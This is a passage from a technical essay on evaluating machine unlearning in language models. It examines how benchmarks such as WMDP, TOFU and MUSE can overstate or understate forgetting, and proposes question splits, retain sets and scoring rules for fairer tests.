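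A model that has lost only the hazardous knowledge should still answer the harmless questions. Easley and Farquhar use this to estimate the ignorance floor for Gemma 2 9B, which scored 58% on WMDP-Cyber before unlearning. They assume that it would guess uniformly on the 108 hazardous questions, getting 27 right, and would keep its 58% accuracy on the 20 harmless ones, getting 11.6 right:

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} = \frac{38.6}{128} \approx 0.30$$

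Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that the 58% is probably too low for the harmless questions, because these tend to be more basic than the rest. If the model answered all 20 correctly, the floor would be 47/128, or about 37%.

The 25% may also be too low, since it assumes that models can't guess the answers to the hazardous questions from their wording. If a model could get 35% of those questions right from the wording alone, the floor would rise to about 39%, even with accuracy on the other questions kept at the original 58%.

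The harmless share of 15.6% is uncertain. If the 128 questions were a random sample, the standard error is 3.2 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 22%. Over that range, the 30% estimate changes by about two points in either direction and the 37% estimate by about five. Another rater might also judge different questions to be harmless.

Easley and Farquhar's own unlearning method ended at 37% accuracy, which they note is the best achievable score if the base model knows every harmless answer. They set training to stop once accuracy fell below 38%, so the match between these two figures is weaker evidence than it looks.

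### Two opposite distortions

Guessable questions can hide real forgetting. If a model lost all hazardous biology knowledge but could still guess the correct answers to the 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues identified, it would score 49% with uniform guessing on the other 868. An evaluator expecting 25% would conclude that unlearning had largely failed.

That is an extreme case, because weaker models may not be able to use all of these cues. Guessable questions can also make forgetting look greater than it is. If the base model gets some of its points by guessing, a method that disrupts its handling of multiple-choice options will lower the score without removing any knowledge. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on WMDP-Bio, about 15 points less than it would have got by always picking the longest option.

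Harmless questions make destructive methods look better. Two methods might both reduce a model to chance on the 108 hazardous questions. With the first, the model still answers all 20 harmless questions correctly and scores 37%. The second also removes the model's knowledge of file permissions and compression, so the score drops to 25%. A table of WMDP scores would rank the second method 12 points ahead, although the only difference is the extra damage.

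Smaller gaps are just as ambiguous. In Easley and Farquhar's comparison, RMU lowered Gemma 2 9B's score to about 34%, three points below their own method. Either losing four harmless answers out of 128 or forgetting slightly more of the hazardous material would produce a gap of that size.

An evaluator can resolve this by labelling each question as harmless or hazardous and reporting accuracy on the two groups separately. If the 15.6% share holds across all 1,987 cybersecurity questions, about 310 of them are harmless. Accuracy on those 310 would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the evaluator could detect a large loss of ordinary computing knowledge and report it as damage instead of counting it as successful forgetting.

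## Testing on questions the method was not fitted to

Removing guessable and harmless questions doesn't help if the developer has already used the remaining ones to build the unlearning method. Training can teach a model to fail particular questions, so a low score on them is weak evidence that the model has lost the underlying knowledge. How new the test questions need to be depends on what the developer claims to have removed.

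### Three kinds of test question

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget photosynthesis and trains it on a forget corpus that includes the sentence "Photosynthesis takes place in the chloroplast." An evaluator can then ask three kinds of question:

- Seen questions use the wording the method trained on, for example by giving the model the start of that sentence to complete.
- Reworded questions ask for the same fact in another way, such as "Which part of a leaf cell turns light into chemical energy?"
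- New-fact questions cover something in the same domain that the corpus never mentions, such as which gas a leaf takes in through its pores.

A company that deletes someone's records from a model claims that the model no longer gives them out, however a user asks. Evaluators can test that claim by using both the questions the method was fitted to and reworded versions of them. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, lists success on the forget prompts and on unseen paraphrases as separate criteria.

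A developer who claims to have removed a hazardous domain is claiming that the model forgot more than the texts used for unlearning. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal forget set for a domain as every training text about it plus every other text that conveys the same information. A real forget corpus is only a sample of that set, so the evaluator needs new-fact questions to find out whether forgetting extends to the rest. Domain-wide forgetting is the claim that matters for WMDP. Li and colleagues contrast their aim with earlier unlearning work, most of which erased particular samples or facts rather than entire domains.

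The same question can be a forget question or a retain question, depending on what the developer wants to remove. If a hospital deletes one patient's record, the model should keep what it knows about the patient's disease, so a question about the disease is a retain question. If a developer wants to remove the whole subject, it is a forget question. The developer should therefore state what it claims to have removed before running the test.

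### Benchmarks that reward fitting

TOFU tests unlearning on the questions the model trained on and on variations of them. Almost every question-and-answer pair contains the full name of its fictitious author, so Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that replaces the answer with an apology if the question or the answer contains the name of an author to be forgotten. The filter blocked every forget question when the task was to forget 1% or 5% of the authors. When it was 10%, the filter blocked 99.7%, missing only one pair that gives just a surname. It left all the retain answers correct.

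The filter achieves this nearly perfect result without any unlearning. The model is unchanged and still has every fact about these authors, and the filter would miss any exchange that didn't name the author.

Some developers test on their training questions even when other questions are available. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful prompts and responses, comes with a held-out test set, but Thaker and colleagues cite two papers whose claims of success were based only on questions also used for training.

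WMDP keeps its forget corpus separate from its questions, which should make fitting harder. But the two look very different, and that creates a temptation. Thaker and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the corpus to recognise hazardous questions, and it did no better than chance, probably because scraped articles don't resemble multiple-choice questions. When they trained it on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions instead, it worked well as a filter. Biology accuracy on the other half was 31.7%, about the same as after RMU. (One published method also trained its classifier on the questions, and the classifier learned to spot a phrase in the prompt.)

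Holding out half of the questions at random stops a method from memorising individual questions, but the method can still learn what WMDP questions look like. Thaker and colleagues recommend also holding out whole formats, such as short-answer questions.

### Forgetting has to hold for every wording

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that forgetting and retaining require different kinds of generalisation. The facts to forget form a short list, but each has to stay forgotten however someone asks for it. Nobody can list all the facts to keep, so a method trains on a few examples and has to leave all other knowledge unchanged. A fact therefore counts as forgotten only if no question about it, in any wording, gets the answer out of the model, whereas the retain score is an average.

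The benchmark covers 25 facts on each of four topics, one of which is the Challenger space shuttle disaster. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the fact and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question, used only in the test, asks for the fact without naming the topic, for example by mentioning only a disaster in January 1986. Each question has 15 variants, ten of them paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training variants and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the test variants, so a method couldn't succeed by adapting to one model's style.

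Peleg and colleagues first unlearned the Challenger facts from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, using a forget set of only direct questions, as in an earlier benchmark. The table shows the percentage of the 25 facts that the model still revealed.

| Model | Direct questions | Direct and indirect | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| After NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 |
| After RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 |

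Judged by direct questions alone, RMU seems to have left one of 25 facts in the model. Adding indirect questions raises the number to 20. Peleg and colleagues also noticed that the RMU model reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but ignored "challenger" in lower case. The method's effect apparently depended on a word, so questions without that word did not trigger it.

The same run also removed knowledge the model should have kept. Accuracy on other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, fell from 44% to zero, while accuracy on more distant topics fell by less than three points.

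Better training data helped most methods. When the training set included reverse questions and a more detailed retain set, the share of facts that NPO left accessible to any type of question dropped from 96% to 12%, but for RMU it stayed at 100%.

These strict counts can overstate what a model knows. A model that knew none of the facts, but had an independent 2% chance of giving the right answer to each of 15 wordings, would still be counted as knowing 26% of them. The reverse questions are also easy, because only two space shuttles were ever lost in flight and a model can name Challenger without knowing the number of seconds. So RMU's 100% on them doesn't show that all 25 facts survived. The 80% on the indirect questions is stronger evidence, since those questions ask for the fact itself. RMU might do better after training on hundreds of articles, which would tie its effect to many words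 instead of one.

### Facts a model can still work out

A model may also lose a fact but keep everything needed to infer it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

In one study, researchers chose 200 facts that each of two open models had learned and applied five unlearning methods to them in several settings. They then asked the model about facts related to each target fact, up to three steps away, and collected those it confirmed with confidence. A judge model rated from 0 to 5 how strongly these facts implied the target. They measured effectiveness as the average relative drop in this rating after unlearning. In most settings, measured effectiveness was at least 20% lower than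 in a test of the target fact alone, and in over half it was more than 30% lower.

Some of the largest percentage drops start from very low scores. In one setting, effectiveness fell 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007, but the method had removed almost nothing to begin with. The drop is more telling for a method that scored 0.959 on the target facts alone and 0.658 once the judge could use related facts. Because the judge does the reasoning, these scores measure what a capable user could piece together from the model's answers, not what the model would conclude unaided.

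Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, had the unlearned model do the reasoning itself. They wrote questions with six logical structures and measured forgetting as the share of the base model's accuracy that was lost. One method subtracts from the model's weights the change that training on the forget texts would produce. On Llama 3.1 8B, it produced 63.5% forgetting on chain questions, such as which continent a person's country of citizenship is in, but only 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence to a false premise. An evaluator who used only chain questions would have reported more than twice as much forgetting as one who used only backward questions.

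Multi-step questions can also exaggerate forgetting. On the same model, RMU's forgetting score was 22% on direct questions and 88% on questions about what several things have in common. Most of the direct answers had survived, so the model probably failed the second group because it could no longer combine the facts or handle that type of question. A wrong answer to a multi-step question is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, although a correct answer is good evidence that it remains, provided the model couldn't have guessed it.

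Developers could try to remove the supporting facts too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compares removing only the target facts with also removing supporting facts, either all that a search can find or a selection meant to block the inference. Removing supporting facts can mean losing ordinary knowledge. To stop a model from working out that Mount Fuji is a volcano, a developer would have to remove either the fact that the mountain has a crater or the explanation of how craters form, and the latter is ordinary geology. Some hazardous conclusions presumably also follow from textbook science. A model that had never read a hazardous text could draw them too, so they belong to the ignorance floor and shouldn't count as a failure of unlearning.

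### How much of WMDP the forget corpus covers

Whether a WMDP question is a reworded question or a new-fact question depends on what the forget corpus covers. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked this with a keyword search in *SHRED*, their paper introducing an unlearning method that needs no retain set. They took the words of seven or more characters from each correct answer, dropped common ones, and searched the corpus for any of the rest. They found a match for 92.9% of biology questions but only 46.1% of cybersecurity questions.

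Hu and colleagues then read five of the cybersecurity matches. Four were coincidences. In one of these, the matching word was "address", which meant a memory location in the question and a network identifier in the corpus. In the fifth, the corpus contained a similar command from which a model might work out the answer. They count the fifth as a real match and infer that a model can learn the answers to roughly 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions from the corpus.

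Five questions are far too few to support that estimate. With one real match in five, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.5% to 72%, so the corpus could teach anywhere from 0.2% to 33% of the questions. That range also assumes a random sample, but Hu and colleagues read the first five matches. The search misses answers made up of short words or numbers, so the true figure could be higher than the 46.1% they treat as a firm upper limit. They also had some stake in finding a mismatch, because their own method lowered cybersecurity accuracy by only about 3 to 5 points.

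They did not read any of the biology matches, so the 92.9% may also include many coincidences. But the biology corpus includes the questions' source papers, so real overlap is likely. WMDP-Bio is probably closer to a test with reworded questions, while WMDP-Cyber is probably closer to a test with new facts.

RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score by 15.8 points, from 44.0% to 28.2%. If the corpus taught 15% of the questions, and the base model did about as well on those as on the others, reducing accuracy on them to chance would lower the overall score by only about 3 points. Even if the corpus taught a third of the questions, the drop would be about 6 points. In both cases, most of the fall would come from questions the corpus never taught.

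A developer who wants to remove a whole domain hopes for this result. General damage to the domain would produce the same result, and Hu and colleagues favour this explanation for RMU. On MMLU, RMU lowered accuracy in computer security from 65% to 45% but in college computer science only from 50% to 49%. The effect evidently extended across security but not to computing in general, which fits either explanation. Distinguishing between them again requires benign control questions of matched difficulty.

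### Unlearning with a twentieth of the corpus

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide more evidence that WMDP scores depend little on the knowledge in the forget corpus, in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*. A coreset is a small subset of a dataset that works about as well as the whole. They unlearned biology from Zephyr-7B with the full forget corpus and with a random 5% of it, averaging over five random draws.

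| Method | WMDP-Bio accuracy, full corpus | WMDP-Bio accuracy, random 5% | MMLU, full corpus | MMLU, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 30.5% | 28.0% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| NPO | 25.9% | 27.5% | 52.2% | 54.1% |

The base model scored 64.7% on WMDP-Bio, so 5% of the texts worked about as well as all of them. More sophisticated ways of choosing the texts gave little or no improvement over random choice.

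A small sample needs more passes. With RMU, one pass over the full corpus is standard, while 1% of the corpus took over 70 passes to reach a similar score, which is about as much training as 0.7 passes over the full corpus. The main difference was the variety of the texts, which hardly affected the score.

A random twentieth of the corpus probably doesn't contain most of the facts that WMDP asks about. Pal and colleagues suspect that the texts overlap heavily, which would make the task easier than it looks. In a more extreme test, they used OpenAI's o1 model to pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity, then trained on only those words, in their original order. This produced most of the fall in accuracy.

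A harmless equivalent would be "chloroplast light glucose stroma", which hardly states a fact. If training on such lists is enough to lower the score, the method is probably acting on the topic's vocabulary, much as RMU did with the word "Challenger". The result means that a low WMDP score isn't evidence that the forget corpus was complete, or that the method removed the particular facts in it. This may not matter to a developer who only wants a model that is useless on the topic.

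If a small part of the corpus is enough for unlearning, as the coreset effect suggests, developers can also hold out whole topics for testing without weakening the unlearning much.

### Splitting facts, wordings and formats

The following procedure is for a developer who claims to have removed a domain of knowledge from a model. It uses separate writers and test-only question types, as in Peleg and colleagues, and adds a split by topic.

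1. List the facts the claim covers and group them by topic. Facts that share a source or imply one another go in the same group, because otherwise a "new" fact may be a near-copy of one in the corpus.
2. Assign whole groups at random, perhaps half to the forget corpus, a quarter to development and a quarter to the final test. Take texts about the development and final groups out of the corpus.
3. Check the separation by reading. Search the corpus for key terms from the set-aside facts, then have someone read a random sample of the matches. With 100 matches the standard error of the share that are real is at most 5 points.
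4. Write two sets of questions, with one person or model writing the development questions and another the final ones.
5. Reserve at least one format for the final test. If development uses four-option questions, the final test could add short written answers and indirect questions.
6. Divide the benign control questions in the same way.
7. Put the final questions away, then run them once on the base model and the unlearned model.

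This produces five groups of forget questions:

| Questions | Facts in the forget corpus? | Wording and format | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Yes | As in the corpus | Development |
| Reworded, development | Yes | First writer, usual format | Development |
| Reworded, final | Yes | Second writer, usual and reserved formats | Once, at the end |
| New-fact, development | No | First writer, usual format | Development |
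| New-fact, final | No | Second writer, usual and reserved formats | Once, at the end |

Someone who claims only that given records were deleted can put all the target facts in the corpus and use the first three rows. Questions about neighbouring facts then become retain questions.

Accuracy on a final group of 400 four-option questions has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points near chance, and the standard error of the difference between two such groups is about 3.1 points. The real uncertainty is larger because results on questions about the same topic tend to be correlated. With ten questions per topic and a correlation of 0.1, both standard errors grow by about 40%. The estimate is therefore more precise if the 400 questions are spread over forty topics instead of ten.

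If accuracy falls on reworded questions but not on new-fact questions, the method has removed what the corpus taught and little else. If it falls on both, a second unlearning run helps explain why. The developer puts the texts about the final topics back into the corpus and keeps everything else the same, including the total amount of training. If accuracy on the final new-fact questions is no lower than in the first run, the method can lower it just as far without those texts. The control questions then help show whether the method generalised to the rest of the domain or damaged it.

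An evaluator who has only WMDP can run a rougher version of this test by removing the articles on one of WMDP's six biology topics from the corpus and comparing accuracy on that topic with and without them.

The final questions become development questions once a developer uses the score to adjust the method or to choose among saved versions of the model. A spare set is worth writing at the start, before the second writer has seen how the method fails.

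## Choosing the retain set and the retain questions

A developer who claims that a model has unlearned hazardous knowledge also claims that it kept everything else. Developers use the retain set during training to preserve that other knowledge, and the retain questions to test whether the finished model still has it. Training with a poorly chosen retain set can damage that knowledge, and the damage can go undetected if the retain questions are poorly chosen.

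In principle the retain set would be all the training data outside the forget corpus. Storage, privacy and access constraints mean developers can rarely use all of it, according to *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), so they take a sample. The sample is typically text held out from the same domain as the forget corpus, as Hu and colleagues note in their SHRED paper, though a good one is often unavailable. WMDP's designers had a good same-domain sample available but decided against using it.

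### Why Wikipedia worked better than biology

Li and colleagues first collected retain texts related to the hazardous topics. For biology, they sampled general biology papers from PubMed, leaving out any that were in the forget corpus or matched keywords for the hazardous topics. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for terms such as "databases", "operating systems" and "web development". They then trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead, because their method performed better when the retain set was unlike the forget corpus. Training on similar texts risked reteaching the model what it was supposed to forget. They published the unused texts for others to try.

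The form of the RMU loss makes this plausible. RMU scrambles activations on the forget text and holds them steady on the retain text. These goals conflict when the forget text is a virology paper and the retain text is a paper on plant cells, which shares a lot of its vocabulary and style and so produces similar activations, but not when the retain text is an article about a cricket season.

Researchers have seen something similar in image classifiers. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), a classifier was trained to forget bees but keep recognising other insects. When training protected the other insects from the first stage onward, the classifier still recognised 5% of bee test images, which the paper counts as impaired forgetting.

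How closely the retain questions resemble the forget questions can also matter more than whether their topics are related. In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025) made a model forget 20 little-known people. One retain set covered topics directly linked to each person, such as a birthplace, and another covered other people in the same profession. With NPO and one other method, the model forgot less when the retain set covered people in the same profession. This surprised the researchers, but it fits Li and colleagues' explanation if a question about one historian looks more like a question about another historian than like a question about a birthplace such as Florence.

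The drawback of using Wikipedia as the retain set is that nothing in training marks the border between dangerous and ordinary biology. A textbook page on how flu vaccines work, for example, resembles the forget corpus in subject and the retain set in tone, and neither part of the loss covers it directly. Whether the model retains this material depends on which features it uses to tell the two collections apart, which could be the subject, the word "virus" or the style of academic prose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that with WikiText their method "cannot determine exactly what knowledge to unlearn and retain".

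Most MMLU questions are too far from the hazardous material to show how much neighboring knowledge unlearning removed. A model can answer a question about contract law whether it lost only weapons research or most of microbiology too. Virology is one of the few MMLU subjects close enough to show the difference, and RMU cut the score on it to about chance.

Some newer methods use both kinds of text. For WMDP, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses a retain set that combines benign academic texts with WikiText. Bushipaka and colleagues recommend several kinds of neighbouring text plus general knowledge, but they tested this on facts about people, not on hazardous knowledge.

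### Harmless questions with an alarming word

Thaker and colleagues tested the border between the forget and retain sets by replacing one randomly chosen wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget corpus. The options for an algebra question, for example, might then be three numbers and "SARS-CoV-2". They dropped 265 questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT" because the new option could have been a correct answer.

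The change should make the exam slightly easier. If the base model knows some answers and guesses uniformly on the rest, its usual score of 58.1% implies that it knows about 44%, and ruling out one option when it guesses would raise its score by almost 5 points. The base model's accuracy did generally rise, but the RMU model's accuracy fell by 28 points overall and by nearly 30 in college biology, to close to chance. A version of RMU with latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains the model to withstand disturbances to its activations, scored below chance in every reported category.

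The RMU model still knew algebra, since it could answer the unaltered questions, but a single word was enough to disrupt its answers. An MMLU score of 57.1% therefore describes its performance only on prompts that don't mention the forgotten topic, which real users often do mention. For example, a hotel manager asking for help with a cancellation policy written during the pandemic might well name the virus.

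The size of the effect depends on which words are inserted. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by a team that includes Thaker, drew the replacement at random from a list of forget-corpus terms. RMU accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, a much smaller drop than with "SARS-CoV-2" alone. Accuracy changed by less than two points for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB (which trains the model to diverge from the base model on forget texts), and some scores rose. The researchers suggest that these methods had made the inserted terms less probable, so the model could rule them out more easily. The weakness seems to come from scrambling activations rather than from unlearning in general.

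Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) extended these tests in *RA²*. They use "forget-adjacent utility" to mean a model's ability to answer harmless questions close to the forgotten topic. All the questions in their comparison come from MMLU and keep their original answers, and only the surrounding text changes. Their method, RA², moves activations on forget texts toward those of nearby retain texts instead of toward a random vector. Scores are percentages.

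| Harmless MMLU question | RMU | RMU with LAT | RA² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56.4 | 57.5 | 56.6 |
| With forget-related content inserted | 51.5 | 46.5 | 55.7 |
| After a cue that sounds related to the hazard | 50.0 | 42.2 | 56.2 |
| After a WMDP question | 29.4 | 24.6 | 43.0 |

On the unchanged questions, the three methods score within about a point of each other. When a WMDP question comes first, the gap between the best and worst methods is 18 points. In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but when a preface to the question mentioned terms such as "biosecurity", it wrote "This is a saaaa".

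Some of these failures matter more than others. A developer may not mind if a model answers badly after a question about weapons, but a model that fails on a question about leaves because a safety notice came first is harder to excuse. An evaluator should also run every altered prompt on the base model, since any extra text can distract a model. As a further control, Ling and colleagues paired each hazard-related cue with a harmless one in front of the same question.

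### Two questions in one prompt

TOFU allows a stricter comparison because researchers can retrain a model without the data about the authors it is meant to forget. Thaker and colleagues put two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. The retrained model made up an answer about the forgotten author and correctly named the retained one, as a successfully unlearned model should.

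The unlearned models generally treated both authors the same way. In one example, a model trained to prefer refusals declined the whole request. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget questions and then corrupts the prompt, let the same request through, and the model named both authors correctly. Across the full test, both methods did well on retain questions asked alone but much worse when these were paired with a forget question, mostly because they refused everything. Gradient ascent scored lower on retain questions asked alone but about the same when they were paired. An evaluator who only asked the questions separately would have ranked gradient ascent too low.

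*BLUR* applies the same idea to four benchmarks. For WMDP, Hu and colleagues turned the biology and chemistry questions into open questions, dropping any that couldn't be answered without the answer options. They then paired each with one of 713 questions on seven college subjects, such as astronomy and sociology. They measured how much of the base model's answer to the college question reappeared, in order, in the unlearned model's answer, with a score of 1 meaning that all of it did.

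| Method on WMDP | College question alone | Paired with a forget question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| SCRUB | 0.33 | 0.10 |

These drops probably overstate the damage. The reference is the base model's answer to the college question alone, and the results include no score for the base model on paired questions. The base model would lose some overlap on those too, because it has to fit two answers into one reply and may word the second differently. In one published example, it explained Euler's theorem differently when a biology question came first.

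The gradient-ascent and NPO models also gave poor answers before any pairing. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a reference model. It was about 1.4 for ordinary answers from the base model and about 100 for answers to the college questions alone after either method, which suggests text close to gibberish. SCRUB's perplexity was only 2.4, so its fall from 0.33 to 0.10 is better evidence that pairing itself does harm.

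### What easily separated questions reward

These failures have a common explanation. If forget questions and retain questions look very different, a method can score well just by detecting the topic and spoiling the answer, much as the keyword filter did on TOFU. Suppose a detector reacts to a share f of the questions in some group, and the model guesses among four options whenever it does. Accuracy in percent then becomes

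$$A_{\text{after}} = 25f + (1-f)\,A_{\text{before}}$$

With invented detection rates, the results might look like this:

| Questions | Accuracy before | Share detected | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget questions | 64% | 95% | 27% |
| Distant retain questions | 58% | 2% | 57% |
| Near retain questions | 60% | 60% | 39% |

The top two rows alone would look like a successful WMDP result. Only the near questions show that the detector also blocks harmless requests. Adding more distant questions would not make the test harder, because even a crude detector can separate virology from contract law.

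Some questions don't belong clearly to either group. Hu and colleagues give the example of whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. This is a routine medical question about a toxin that someone could also use as a weapon. A topic detector has to assign it to one group or the other, while a model that had lost only the hazardous details could answer it.

### Facts that appear in both corpora

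The test is better when the forget corpus and the retain set overlap in topic, but the score becomes ambiguous if they share facts. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for shared facts in MUSE. It used a language model to break both collections into simple statements, each linking two things by a relation, such as "Harry Potter attends Hogwarts", and counted any statement that appeared in both as shared.

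| MUSE corpus | Statements in the forget corpus | Also in the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| News | 24,763 | 31.7% |
| Books | 41,123 | 33.7% |

When a fact is in both the forget set and the retain set, the forget loss and the retain loss push the model in opposite directions. A model that still knows the fact is scored as a failure on the forget questions, even though it may have kept the fact because of training on the retain set. On News, Jiang and colleagues tested one version of gradient ascent with 126,224 questions generated from all the statements. The entailment score, the share of written answers that a judge model classifies as implying the correct answer, was 41%. It fell to 31% when they used only the 69,609 questions about unshared facts.

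Jiang and colleagues' scores show that the overlap made unlearning look less effective than it was, although they write in places that it leads evaluators to overestimate unlearning. The two scores imply that the model got about 54% of the questions on shared facts right. Some of that gap may predate unlearning, because those facts appeared in both collections and the model may have learned them better.

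The one-third figure is approximate. In a manual check of sampled passages, 76% of the extracted statements were accurate for News and 61% for Books. The method also misses shared facts when their wording differs between the two corpora.

How to handle a shared fact depends on the goal. If a company is deleting one person's documents, the model should keep any fact that other documents also contain, so the evaluator drops the question about it. If the fact is hazardous, the developer should instead delete it from the retain set and keep the question. Li and colleagues' keyword filter for biology papers was a step toward this, but it can't catch a hazardous fact in a passage that uses none of the listed words.

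### Splits that were not independent

A retain set can affect the forget score even when it shares no facts with the forget questions. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 fictitious authors. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions and tested it on held-out questions about other authors. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, even though facts about one invented author reveal nothing about another.

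Feng and colleagues conclude that TOFU contains spurious correlations and that training on retain data may introduce knowledge about the forget set. A more modest reading is that the model may have become better at the question format, or learned that the right option tends to match an author's background, as in the question about the Chilean novelist. Either would raise the score without the model learning any facts about the held-out authors.

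In an unlearning evaluation, a retain set made of multiple-choice questions can therefore raise accuracy on the forget questions and hide real forgetting. A method that trains on forget questions might also damage the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, which would lower retain scores even though the model had retained the facts.

A control run can detect the first effect. The developer trains a copy of the base model on the retain set alone, with no forget loss, and compares its forget score with the original's. If the score rises from 60% to 66%, the retain set accounts for a 6-point shift, and the copy is a fairer baseline for the unlearned model than the base model is. Those 6 points could reflect facts or test-taking skill, and repeating the run with the retain material rewritten as plain prose would help to separate the two.

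### Near, middle and far questions

Retain questions should come from several distances, with a separate score for each. For a model that has unlearned hazardous virology, the groups might look like this:

| Group | Harmless example | What a fall would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Why do people need a new flu vaccine each year? | The border took in ordinary virology |
| Middle | What does yeast produce when it ferments sugar? | The damage reaches general biology |
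| Far | Which treaty ended the First World War? | The damage is general |
| Far, with a forget-related word added | The same question, with a virus among the options | The method reacts to vocabulary |

The base model should answer the near, middle and far questions about equally well. With 400 questions in a group and accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points. For the last group, the evaluator also needs a version with an equally odd but harmless term, such as "photolithography", because a model might answer less accurately whenever an option looks out of place.

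How close a retain question is to the material being forgotten is a judgment, and a question can be close in subject, vocabulary or form. In work on making models forget people, Bushipaka and colleagues describe neighbours of all three kinds: facts linked to the person, people in a similar role, and unrelated questions with the same wording, such as when someone was born. They note that existing datasets usually cover only one kind.

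If the retain set includes near texts, the near questions should ask about facts that those texts don't contain. Otherwise a good score may mean only that the method protected the sentences it trained on. The developer should also report how much of the retain set training used. Many implementations pair each forget example with one retain example per pass. In TOFU's largest task, which has 400 forget examples, five passes can cover at most 2,000 of the 3,600 retain examples.

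No test can settle whether a lower score on near questions counts as damage, because the developer may have wanted some loss there. Thaker and colleagues point out that if retain questions depend on the material to be removed, effective unlearning should lower the score on them. They criticise RWKU, a benchmark about forgetting celebrities, for assuming that a model can always lose the target knowledge and keep related knowledge. The methods tested in the RWKU paper could not do both well.

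In hazardous-knowledge unlearning, how much loss of near-topic knowledge is acceptable probably depends on the field. Li and colleagues argue that a model can lose the history of bioweapons programmes with little harm to medicine, whereas most cybersecurity knowledge serves defenders as well as attackers. Such losses are therefore easier to justify in biology than in security, though losing introductory virology is harder to justify than losing weapons history.

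Before they see any results, developers should decide which near questions the model must still answer and which it may lose. Experts can sort the questions and mark any they disagree on as disputed. Suppose the model may lose 60 of 300 near questions, and its accuracy on those drops from 60% to 25% while its accuracy on the other 240 holds steady. The overall near score falls by 7 points. A method that lowered accuracy evenly across all 300 questions could produce the same fall, and a developer who labelled the questions only afterwards could present either result as intended.

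## Scoring a multiple-choice answer

A language model only assigns a probability to each possible next token, so an evaluator needs a rule for deciding from those probabilities whether the model answered a question correctly. Evaluators use several such rules, and a model can pass a question under one and fail it under another.

### Five rules for one question

The earlier question "Which part of a plant cell carries out photosynthesis?" has the options (A) nucleus, (B) chloroplast, (C) ribosome and (D) cell wall. Here, q is the question alone and x is the full prompt, which contains the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:". Option i has the text a_i, which is |a_i| tokens long.

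Letter scoring picks the likeliest of the four letters:

$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(\ell \mid x)$$

Scoring the most probable answer letter as the model's choice assumes that a model that contains the relevant knowledge can also match it to the right letter. Because this rule ignores all other tokens, a letter can be scored as the answer even if its probability is one in a million.

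A stricter rule requires the correct letter ℓ* to be the likeliest token in the model's whole vocabulary V:

$$\arg\max_{t \in V} P(t \mid x) = \ell^*$$

Strict scoring assumes that a model with the knowledge will also follow the expected format. Any answer that passes strict scoring also passes letter scoring, so the strict score can never be higher than the letter score. A model that has stopped producing letters gets a strict score of zero, rather than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

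Text scoring drops the letters and compares the options' wording:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{i}\ \frac{1}{|a_i|} \log P(a_i \mid x)$$

Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, so dividing by length keeps long options from losing just because they are long. The assumption is that the model assigns a higher probability to the wording of the true answer than to that of the false ones.

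Cloze scoring uses the same formula with q in place of x, so the prompt omits the options and the model has to favour the right wording from memory. Feng and colleagues print a text-scoring formula that conditions on the question alone, which makes it cloze scoring in the terms used here. Anyone comparing papers therefore needs to check whether the prompt included the options.

The last rule has the model generate a reply, usually by taking the most likely token at each step. A person or program then grades the reply by the answer letter it contains or by its content. This assumes that the model's knowledge appears in its reply and that the grader recognises it.

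The probabilities in this example are invented. With the options shown, the most likely first token is "The", at 0.40. The letters A to D get 0.03, 0.08, 0.02 and 0.05. The token "chloroplast" gets 0.06, "cell" gets 0.02, and "nucleus" and "ribosome" get 0.01 each. After "cell", the probability of "wall" is 0.95. With the options hidden, "chloroplast" gets 0.30, "cell" gets 0.005, and "nucleus" and "ribosome" still get 0.01 each. The probability of "wall" after "cell" falls to 0.30.

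| Rule | Result | Scored as |
|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | B (0.08) beats D (0.05) | Right |
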